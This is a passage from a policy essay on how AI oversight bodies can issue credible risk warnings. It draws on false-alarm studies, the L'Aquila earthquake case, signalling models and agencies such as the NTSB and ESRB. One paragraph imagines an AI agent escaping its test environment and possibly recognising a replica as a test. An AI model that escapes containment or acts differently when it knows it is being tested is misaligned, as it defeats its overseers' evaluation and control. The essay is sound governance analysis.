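Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks, including acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. In 32, the evidence was still unsettled. In 11, regulators had never acted. In 7, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for instance by looking at only one type of cancer. The remaining 6 were trade-offs between risks.

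In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox objects that an earlier version of the review labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", sometimes by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measured fact or an ambiguous statistical association as causal. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

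Their definition also makes a false alarm very hard to confirm. Proving that something is harmless takes much longer than raising a suspicion, and they note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. Many of the 32 unsettled cases may be false alarms that nobody will ever be able to confirm. Of the settled cases, 28 were real and 4 were false alarms, but these cases came from a list of accusations and are not a fair sample of warnings.

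For a warning-only body, the exclusion of the 11 unregulated cases matters most. One of them is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so it did not count as a regulatory mistake. But vaccination rates in Britain fell, which makes it a clear example of a false alarm that changed conduct without any legal force. (Not all 11 alarms were groundless. The list includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.)

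The review therefore gives good reason to distrust anyone who simply asserts that past warnings were false. It is weak evidence for its broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, because it did not count the two in the same way. A very low number of false alarms would not necessarily be a good sign either, since a body with a threshold of 2% should expect plenty of them, and one that has almost none is probably waiting too long. Hansen and Tickner similarly suggest that regulators' focus on avoiding false alarms has led to more misses.

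The swine flu case shows how a sensible decision can turn out badly. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 pandemic had cost the American economy $3.9 billion. If the vaccine prevented all the damage from a repeat, a probability of only about 3.5% was enough to justify the programme on financial grounds alone.

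The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated. By mid-December the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was more common among the vaccinated, and the government suspended the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Including legal costs, the programme cost roughly $225 million. That would raise the break-even probability to nearly 6%, without counting any deaths or illnesses.

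A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of this, although officials apparently considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They may have been right, since in 1957 the flu arrived before most of the vaccine did. But storage would have avoided the worst harm of the false alarm, and the committee should have examined it openly. An AI oversight body could likewise recommend that a company prepare a shutdown or build a safeguard before recommending that the company use it.

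Hansen and Tickner also found that a false alarm does less damage when people have alternatives, as food companies did with irradiation. Withdrawing one AI model does its users little harm if they can switch to another that is nearly as good. Withdrawing every model with a shared weakness would harm them much more, so an industry-wide warning needs either stronger evidence or a milder request.

### L'Aquila and the cost of reassurance

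A body that decides not to raise an alarm can stay silent, describe what it knows, or tell people they are safe. Italian officials did the last of these in 2009, shortly before an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people.

Small tremors had shaken the area since January. A local laboratory technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, predicted earthquakes from radon gas, and at least two of his predictions were false alarms. Some people left their towns. On 31 March the civil protection department brought its Major Risk Commission to L'Aquila. The seismologist Thomas Jordan later chaired an international inquiry into earthquake forecasting for the Italian government. His paper *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) describes a wiretap in which the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that the aim was to "reassure the public".

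Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the press that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. That was wrong. The commission concluded only that small tremors were not a sure predictor of a large one, which Jordan calls correct but incomplete.

Late on 5 April a stronger tremor struck. Vincenzo Vittorini and his family discussed whether to spend the night outside, as was the custom in the region. He remembered the official statements and persuaded them to stay inside. The main earthquake came a few hours later, and their building collapsed, killing his wife and daughter.

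The officials were probably right not to order an evacuation. By Jordan's account, an alarm a week before the earthquake would have been over 100 times more likely to be false than staying silent was to mean missing an earthquake. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) compared costs and benefits and found that evacuation is rarely worthwhile. They recommended focusing future precautions on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. According to Gulia (2016), the earthquake probability in L'Aquila was still too low in that analysis to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings.

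But the tremors had also raised the probability of a large earthquake, perhaps a hundredfold. A family that would accept 10,000 uncomfortable nights outdoors to escape one collapse should go outside when the probability of collapse is about 1 in 10,000. Evidence far too weak to justify emptying a city could therefore easily justify a night in the car. Jordan writes that the officials let themselves be drawn into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake would come, and that people heard an "anti-alarm". Because of that reassurance, at least one family abandoned the old custom, which silence would have left in place.

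In October 2012 an Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. They were charged with assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. Many scientists protested as if the charge were failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, argue that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down risks to calm the public, and faced few consequences if they were wrong.

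The trial judge, Marco Billi, blamed the scientists for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a media operation, according to Physics World. An appeal court cleared all six in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two. The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals a year later, as INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

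The courts ultimately blamed the person who had told the public there was no danger, which seems better than blaming the scientists. Even so, criminal trials are a poor way to deter false reassurance. An expert who fears prison may warn about everything or refuse to speak, and neither would have helped the Vittorinis.

Jordan's inquiry recommended a better remedy in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011). It advised authorities to set alert thresholds by analysing costs and benefits. It also advised agencies to publish probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as crises, and to test their forecasting models against what happens next. Regular figures would have let people in L'Aquila see that the risk had risen above its usual level, without a special meeting to calm them.

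An AI oversight body will often have to report that it found little to worry about, and it can avoid giving false reassurance by being specific. "Low risk" could mean one chance in 100 or one in a million. A careful body would give a range, list which models and dangers it examined, and state which ordinary precautions people should keep taking. It should also never let a company or minister announce its conclusion before it has finished its assessment.

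### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that averts harm can look like a false alarm, so an effective body can look worse than a useless one. Suppose a body issues 100 warnings, each with a true 20% chance of harm. If everyone ignores them, harm follows about 20 warnings and the other 80 are false alarms. If half the recipients act and their precautions work, harm follows about 10 warnings and about 90 look false, and if all the recipients act, all 100 look false.

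In the late 1970s, scientists worried that the nitrites used to preserve bacon could form cancer-causing nitrosamines. In 1978 the US government lowered the permitted level of nitrites and required producers to add a compound that blocks the reaction. Critics later called the episode one of the great unfounded health scares. Hansen and Tickner point out that within a year after monitoring began, almost all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. The measurements show that the suspected cause was present and that the response removed it, though they do not prove that anyone escaped cancer.

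Swine flu is easier to judge because the virus did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries that had not vaccinated against it. Places or companies that did nothing can show what would have happened to those that acted. But the comparison can mislead if the warnings that recipients ignore are mainly those they have good reason to doubt.

A body should prepare for this argument before it issues a warning, because afterwards both sides will be tempted to rewrite what it predicted. It can write a short, dated record and publish it, or deposit it with an outside party if parts must stay secret. The record should give the probability of harm by a stated date if nobody acts, and the probability if the addressee does what the body asks. It should also describe how the harm would come about, which early signs the body expects, and what result would convince the body that it was wrong.

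Unlike seismologists, an AI oversight body can also check a warning by recreating the danger. Suppose a body warns that an agent has a 30% chance of escaping its test environment within three months, but less than 5% if the company closes two named connections. The company closes them and the agent does not escape. The body can then put a saved copy of the agent in a sealed replica of the old environment, with both connections open, and repeat the task 40 times. If the agent gets out in 12 runs, the danger was almost certainly real. If it never gets out, the body probably overestimated the danger, unless the agent recognised the replica as a test.

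A rerun can show that an escape was possible, but not how much harm would have followed, which may depend on what the agent found outside or whether a criminal took advantage. It also requires the company to keep the old model, its settings and its logs. A company that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to delete them, so a body that relies on consent should have the company promise in the access agreement to keep them, before there is anything to warn about.

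## How credibility is built and lost

Rerunning an agent can show that a warning was sound, but only after the recipient has decided whether to believe it. A company making that decision will assume, often correctly, that an AI oversight body wants more caution than the company does. In the example above, society should act on a 2% risk, while the company would rather wait until the risk reaches 17%. Even a scrupulous body would ask for precautions the company does not want, so the company has a reason to discount its warnings. The body then has a reason to exaggerate to compensate.

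### What a biased body can still communicate

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a well-informed sender reveals to a receiver when their interests differ. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then acts. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the sender faces no direct penalty for any message and the receiver cannot check it.

Suppose the body knows the risk from a new AI system, a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the company considers every value equally likely. The company chooses a level of precaution *y* on the same scale. It wants *y* to equal *r*, so its loss is (*y* − *r*)². The body wants a little more precaution, *r* + *b*, so its loss is (*y* − *r* − *b*)². The number *b* is called the body's bias, though the two may want different levels simply because the company bears little of the harm.

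Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the company took every report literally, a body that saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6. Once the company learned to subtract 0.1, the body would start reporting 0.7, and exact numbers would soon stop being informative.

Two rough messages can survive. Let the body report "low" when the risk is below some boundary *a*, and raise an alarm when it is above. A company that hears "low" knows only that the risk is between 0 and *a*, so it chooses the middle, *a*/2. If it hears an alarm, it chooses (1 + *a*)/2. The body will respect the boundary only if the two responses are equally good for it when the risk is exactly *a*. Its ideal level of precaution, *a* + *b*, must then lie halfway between them:

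*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

The boundary is above zero only if *b* is below 1/4. A body with a larger bias would raise the alarm whatever it saw, and the company would ignore it.

At a bias of 0.1, the boundary between reporting "low" and raising an alarm is a risk of 0.3. The company takes precautions of 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after an alarm. A body that sees a risk of 0.25 wants precautions of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly reports "low". Exaggerating would lead to more precaution than even a cautious body wants. But every risk above 0.3 gets the same alarm, so the company treats a risk of 0.35 like one of 0.95.

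With a bias of 0.1, the company would learn no more from five alarm levels than from two. In this model, each level has to cover a range 4*b* wider than the level below it. The second of three levels would therefore be at least 0.4 wide and the third at least 0.8, which together is more than the whole scale. Halving the bias to 0.05 would make room for a third level.

The discount also hurts the body, whose average loss with two messages is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could bind itself to report the exact risk and the company believed it. A body should therefore welcome rules that make exaggeration difficult, even though it would sometimes like to exaggerate.

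The same formula covers a body that wants less caution than its audience does. With a bias of −0.1, the boundary moves to 0.7, so an alarm means the risk is above 0.7, while "low" covers any risk below that. If critics are right that METR is too close to Anthropic, the public should therefore take METR's alarms more seriously and its reassurances less seriously.

Published warnings are rarely pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An oversight body comes close to verifiable disclosure when it publishes its test results. Redactions make the publication more like cheap talk, because readers have to take the body's word for whatever the company removed.

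### Reputation over many warnings

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows how biased the sender is, but a real addressee usually has to infer this from the sender's conduct. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) covers this case. The receiver does not know whether an adviser shares its interests, and can judge only by whether past advice was accurate and useful. An honest adviser becomes credible by being right repeatedly. A hostile adviser also has a reason to give accurate advice for a while, since each accurate report makes a later lie more valuable. It lies when a single deception is worth more to it than the trust it would lose.

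A record of accurate warnings helps an AI oversight body least when it makes its largest request, which is when it most needs to be believed. Suppose the body has issued a hundred accurate warnings about minor flaws and now asks a company to halt its main product. The company can reply that an alarmist would have built up the same record.

A body can weaken that reply by having more to lose from false warnings. One with secure funding for ten years would lose a lot, whereas one whose grant runs out in three months would not. A body can also increase the size of its requests gradually, so that it has some record at each size.

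Concern for reputation can also make an honest body too reluctant to warn. After two alarms that came to nothing, its members may hold back a justified third for fear of looking alarmist.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Both models assume that receivers calculate how to respond to a warning. The best evidence on how people do respond comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and everyone soon finds out whether the storm came. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

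In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other influences, such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places.

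Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. Storms may be harder to read on radar in some areas, which could cause both more false alarms and more deaths.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The study estimated that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

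But the households did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the perceived one, and the perceived ratio did not predict whether people acted. If false alarms were discouraging people, it was not because they had tracked how often the alarms occurred. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers produced an interview, so the households may have been unusual.

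A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed about 4,160 people online in 12 southeastern states. The average false alarm ratio in their counties was about 87%, but on average they guessed 39%. The actual ratio did not predict whether they had taken action after a warning. Those who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Respondents also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

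### The road-salting experiment

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn avoided that problem with an experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Psychology students played the manager of a road company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

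LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports the experiment, whose analysis included 354 students. A computer advised most of them to salt the roads whenever the chance of a freeze reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. These thresholds produced false alarm ratios of 68%, 64%, 60% and 53%, respectively. Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of a freeze. A control group got only a temperature forecast.

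Students who received the most false alarms made worse decisions and trusted the forecasts less. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% cut false alarms but made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Compliance fell again in the group with the fewest false alarms, possibly because the advice missed many freezes.

Adding the probability worked better. Among students whose advice used the correct 20% threshold, it reduced the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991, nearly halfway to the best possible figure of $920. Compliance also rose, but the gain in trust was small and uncertain. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included* (2015).

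American forecasters had meanwhile chosen the other remedy and raised their threshold for tornado warnings, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017). That reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons defended the change by citing his finding on casualties. The experiment gives the change little support, but it tested students who stood to lose only imaginary money, so it is weak evidence of how families respond to tornado warnings.

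### Floods in Japan

*Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) examined 127 Japanese municipalities hit by floods in 2018. Those with higher false alarm ratios had more deaths, injuries and property losses. Municipalities where warnings had missed more floods were not harmed more, perhaps because residents who had lived through an unannounced flood were more careful.

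The result looks stronger than it is. Kotani and colleagues had false alarm ratios for only four prefectures and assigned each municipality its prefecture's ratio, so in effect they compared four places, which might differ in many other ways. They also measured the ratios during the 2018 floods and assumed that earlier warnings had been equally accurate.

They also describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada in which frequent evacuation advice made people more likely to leave at first, but the effect faded. People who had grown used to frequent advice also treated its absence as a reason to stay. An AI oversight body that warns often may find that companies take its silence as approval, so it should say plainly which systems it has not examined.

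Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, built a computer model of how trust affects flood damage over 1,000 years. The model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it is not evidence that they do, but it shows when such an effect would matter. A community's preparedness is the average of its memory of past floods and its trust in warnings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the standard version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss. Three false alarms in a row therefore reduce trust by 0.3 and preparedness by 0.15. By the model's damage formula, the next flood then does about 27% more damage than it would have without the false alarms, even if forecasters predict it correctly.

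Trust mattered more in the simulations where floods were rare. People there had little memory of disaster to make them careful, and forecasters had few chances to earn trust by being right. As forecasts improved, setting the warning threshold according to how false alarms and misses affected trust became more important. AI resembles the places with rare floods, since nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. But forecasts of AI disasters are still poor, and Sawada and colleagues advise forecasters to improve accuracy before adjusting thresholds to protect trust.

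### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and Lim asked what people had done, and LeClerc and Joslyn watched decisions in a game. Kotani and colleagues also cite a survey by Ripberger and others, in which people exposed to more false alarms and more misses trusted the weather service less and said they would be less willing to act next time. Such stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

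People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In Trainor's survey, 41% described it as a reasonable forecast that did not come true, while 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have issued. Others thought of a siren test. A family that sees a funnel cloud pass five miles away may feel they had a lucky escape, even though official statistics may count the warning as a false alarm.

Lim's odd result may arise because people who pay attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and are more likely to take shelter. Perceived false alarms would then correlate with more action even if each one made people slightly less likely to act.

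The studies also covered too narrow a range of false-alarm rates to show what a very accurate system would achieve. In the salting experiment, more than half of the warnings were false in every group. About 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 87% to 95% may change very little for people who already expect most warnings to be false.

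Overall, false alarms probably make householders somewhat less likely to act, but they seldom destroy trust the way the fable suggests. A body choosing its warning threshold can probably expect one more false alarm to reduce trust slightly, at least if its audience behaves like these householders.

### Companies and ministers are not householders

A family under a tornado warning has minutes to decide and usually no expert to ask. Going to the basement takes little effort, and the family has nothing to gain from proving the forecaster wrong. An AI company has days or weeks, its own researchers, and often better evidence than the body that warned it. Heeding the warning may cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and it can hire people to attack the warning in public.

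False alarms may therefore do more damage with a company than with a household. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. A company is more likely to use each false alarm as an argument against the next warning than to grow tired of warnings and forget to respond, as a household might. It also won't feel the relief that Lim's respondents reported if it has delayed a product for nothing.

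A company can also ignore warnings from a body with a perfect record, because it may accept the body's risk estimate and still think the precaution is too expensive. Crawford and Sobel's model describes the relationship between the body and the company better than the tornado studies do, because it assumes a conflict of interest.

Ministers are somewhere in between. Few can judge the technical evidence, so like householders they rely on whether the source seems trustworthy. But they have advisers and political interests, and they will remember being embarrassed by a precaution that later looked foolish. The tornado studies apply best to the wider public, including a company's customers and ordinary employees, whose reaction may decide whether the company responds.

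The small number of companies building frontier AI is also a problem. An average over thousands of families is a useful guide to the next thousand, but with only a handful of companies, one hostile chief executive could matter more than any average.

### Sound, useful and fair

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and his co-authors concluded that scientific advice about the environment and development needs credibility, relevance and perceived fairness to influence decisions. By credibility they meant only that the evidence and arguments are technically sound. Relevant advice answers a question the decision maker faces, in time to use the answer. Advice seems fair when the people it affects believe that the advisers were unbiased and took their interests and values seriously.

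Improving one quality can damage another. METR's staff inside Anthropic can produce sounder and more timely findings than outsiders could, but critics may think the staff are too friendly with the company to be fair. The UN panel draws its members from many countries, which makes its findings more acceptable to governments that distrust American companies. But getting 40 people to agree takes time, and a report that arrives after a model's release is less relevant.

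The distinction helps to diagnose why an addressee ignored a warning. A company that says "your test was flawed" needs better evidence, while one that says "you never listened to our engineers" may respond to a fairer procedure but probably not to more data. Because the theory rests on case studies, it does not show how much influence a body would gain by improving any one quality.

### Supports for trust, from the best tested to the least

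Stated probabilities are the best-tested support for a warning, because of the road-salting experiment. The students who did best in it had both a recommendation and a probability, so an oversight body should publish both. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment with costs and losses, compared a flat recommendation with a stated probability and found that a forecast's influence depends on whether it supports what people would do anyway or requires them to change course. Nearly every AI warning requires somebody to change course, so a body should not assume that a probability will help as much as it did with road salt.

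Small probabilities are especially difficult to communicate. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile at any probability of freezing above about 17%. Between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. A body that warns at 2% could easily have the same problem. It could print its threshold beside the estimate, or say how far the risk exceeds its usual level. LeClerc notes that comparisons of this kind prompt people to take precautions, sometimes more than they should.

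There is some practical support for keeping a scored record of past warnings. Kotani and colleagues report that floods followed only 17% of Japan's flood warnings in 2012 but 41% in 2017, after the meteorological agency had adopted better measures of rainfall. The share of floods that it warned about also rose, from 80% to 95%. An agency has to track its results to know that it has improved on both counts. But people won't trust an agency more because of a record they never see, and Lim's respondents had little idea how their forecasters were doing, whereas companies and ministers have staff who would read such a record.

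An AI oversight body needs a way to score itself before a catastrophe happens. It could publish forecasts that events will settle within months, such as whether a company's next model will cross the danger line that company has set. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower averages are better. If events have a true chance of 30%, a body that says 30% will average 0.21, and one that says 70% will average 0.37. After 40 such forecasts, the exaggeration would be obvious. Scoring thus penalizes exaggeration, and Kartik's model suggests that messages can carry more information when lying is penalized. A body with a good score on routine forecasts could still commit the late betrayal in Sobel's model.

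The evidence for public correction is indirect. LeClerc cites research linking people's tolerance of false alarms to their ability to recognise the cause, including work on driver warning systems. Trainor and colleagues point out that American forecasters have no routine way to tell the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. People supply their own explanations, and a few interviewees thought forecasters had lied. An AI body should explain a false alarm as prominently as it announced the warning, and say whether it has changed its methods.

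None of the weather studies tested rules on appointment, removal, funding or conflicts of interest. The case for such rules rests on theory and on Cash's case studies. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, these rules affect how large the bias is and whether the recipient of a warning can estimate it. Disclosing a conflict helps readers interpret a warning, but only removing the conflicted person reduces the bias itself. Long-term money from donors with no stake in the outcome removes one source of bias and gives the body a future it would not want to risk.

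Protection from dismissal matters mainly when an oversight body has bad news to report. If a minister can remove the chair at will, readers will suspect that the body has softened its findings and will have little reason to trust its reassurances. Fixed terms, with removal only for stated misconduct, would help. Mengesha proposes a panel with rotating members to limit capture. Rotation brings in people with fewer ties to the companies, but it also replaces members who have built a personal record, so staggered terms seem better than replacing everyone at once.

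Appointing people with a range of views can reduce the bias too. If an alarm needs a majority, the members in the middle decide, so a company cannot blame it on a few enthusiasts. Publishing dissent lets outsiders see how the members split. Suppose the median member of a panel puts a risk at 5%, and the most sceptical quarter put it below 1%. The company will quote the sceptics, but if the panel's threshold is 2%, readers can see that most members were above it and read why the others were not. The company would have a much better argument against the warning if the panel published only a unanimous statement and the disagreement leaked later.

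## Making the addressee answer: accident investigators, financial-risk boards and legal review

A company can believe a warning and still not act on it, and if it doesn't have to reply, outsiders may not learn why. A duty to reply requires a company that refuses to act to give reasons that critics can test. None of the new AI bodies can demand such a reply from a developer. Four older institutions get replies from at least some of their addressees, and all four follow roughly the same steps in handling their findings.

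| Step | US National Transportation Safety Board | US Chemical Safety Board | European Systemic Risk Board | Sweden's Lagrådet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Causes of a transport accident | Causes of a chemical accident | A danger to the whole financial system | Legal faults in a draft bill |
| Publication | Yes | Yes | If its members agree to it | Yes, with the bill |
| Deadline for reply | 90 days, or 30 if urgent | 180 days for two federal departments | Set in each recommendation | None, but the reply appears in the bill |
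| Who has to reply | By law, only the Secretary of Transportation | By law, only those two departments | Anyone who receives a recommendation, but not a warning | The government, under its own handbook |
| Who judges the reply | The board | The board | The board | Parliament |
| After a bad reply | Public "unacceptable" status, reports to Congress | Public "unacceptable" status | The board informs the EU's member governments | Parliament can reject the bill |

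### The National Transportation Safety Board

After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends recommendations to those who can act on them. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the board asks recipients to say what they have done, what they will do, and by when. It then tells the recipient whether the answer is good enough and gives the recommendation a public status. The board keeps checking until it closes the recommendation, which usually takes several years, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. An airline or manufacturer can ignore a recommendation, but anyone can see that it is still awaiting a response.

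NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists several ways to close a recommendation. The recipient may have done what the board asked, done more, or reached the same goal another way. The board uses "unacceptable action" when the recipient disagrees and the board sees no point in arguing further. The category for alternative solutions would suit AI well. A developer often knows better than an outsider how to fix its own system, and if it could choose its own remedy, it would have less excuse to reject a sound warning because the suggested one was clumsy.

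NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, and the rate hardly changed in between. Figures this steady are probably running totals, which can hide a bad year. If recipients had accepted 82% of 12,000 earlier recommendations and then accepted only half of 300 new ones, the total would fall by less than one percentage point.

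The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, looks less compliant. It received 1,396 of the 1,752 aviation recommendations the NTSB had made since 2000, according to InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*. The NTSB had either closed nearly a quarter of these as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about a third had an unacceptable response. The FAA belongs to the only department that must reply by law, so a duty to reply does not guarantee agreement.

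Automatic train control is the best-known case of long resistance to a safety recommendation. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. The NTSB repeated and strengthened the advice after later collisions, and in 1990 put it on its first list of "most wanted" improvements. The regulator and the railways replied that the technology was immature and too expensive.

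In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its driver was texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month Congress made automatic control compulsory on many main lines. The railways missed the 2015 deadline, Congress extended it, and they did not finish the work until the end of 2020. Decades of replies to the NTSB had achieved much less than the disaster and the law did, but the NTSB's long campaign probably helped Congress act quickly because the remedy was already familiar.

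The refusals may have been reasonable. When the railway regulator wrote its rules in 2010, it estimated that the systems would cost roughly twenty times what their safety benefits were worth. The NTSB does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, so "unacceptable" means only that the recipient has not done what the board wanted. An AI body that judges replies should give separate verdicts on whether the company has acted and whether its reasons for not acting are good.

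### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) does a similar job for chemical accidents on a budget of $14 million a year. By law, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Labor must answer its recommendations. In May 2026, 116 of its 1,035 recommendations were open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026), so it had closed 89%. Many of the open ones may be recent, since CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) counts 161 recommendations from the reports it issued in quick succession to clear its backlog. The CSB can also close a recommendation that the recipient has refused, so the share adopted may be lower than 89%.

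A recipient can also promise action and never finish it. In 2006 the CSB recommended that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, write a national standard for combustible dust, which can explode in factories. Two years later a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. For those eight years it could truthfully answer that work was under way. A body that judges replies needs to ask for dated steps and change its verdict when the recipient misses a date.

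The CSB is politically weaker than its closure rate might suggest. The White House proposed abolishing it in 2025, but Congress funded it for the 2026 financial year, according to JD Supra's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*. In April 2026 the White House again proposed no funding for the board, this time for the year starting in October, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. Safety+Health reported that the board was still holding public meetings in June.

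The threat to the CSB came from the government, and the companies it investigates have defended it. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*, the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, called the CSB's reports and recommendations a valuable resource and said it was lobbying to keep the agency. Companies probably support the board both because its reports help them avoid accidents and because it cannot fine them.

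A government can also weaken the board by leaving seats empty. In November 2025 the CSB had only two of its five members, according to EPA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office that audits it. The two must agree on every decision. If one left, the other could not approve investigation reports or safety recommendations, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. Members serve fixed five-year terms, but the president does not have to nominate a successor when a term ends.

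The two remaining members still publicly opposed the government's plan to loosen rules on chemical disasters, calling it "a significant step backwards", according to SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*. This is good evidence of their independence, though it probably did not help their budget. An AI body could reduce the risk of empty seats by letting members stay until their successors arrive.

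### The European Systemic Risk Board

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for shared risks. It can issue a warning, which describes a danger, or a recommendation, which also asks someone to act on it. Only a recommendation carries the duty to "act or explain". The addressee must tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, or justify doing nothing (ESRB, 2021).

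The ESRB then grades the answer. An addressee that has done nothing can still get a good grade if the ESRB finds its explanation sufficient. This makes sense if the recommendation was mistaken or the danger has passed. If the ESRB finds the explanation inadequate, it informs the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament can call the ESRB's chair to a hearing, but neither step forces the addressee to act.

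Frank Dierick, writing in Financial Forum, reports a very high rate of compliance with ESRB recommendations. He credits the duty to act or explain, the possibility of publication, and the ESRB's composition. The governors of national central banks sit on its General Board, so many of the authorities that receive a recommendation also helped adopt it. That should make them more willing to comply, but it probably also discourages the ESRB from asking for anything they strongly oppose. An AI oversight body with laboratory executives among its members could get excellent compliance for the same reasons.

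A reply can also escape public criticism. The ESRB reply form that the Dutch central bank completed in October 2021 lets the respondent indicate how confidential its answers should be (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2021). If a weak explanation stays confidential, the addressee has to satisfy only the ESRB, and outsiders cannot tell whether the ESRB should have accepted it.

### Housing warnings in 2016 and 2019

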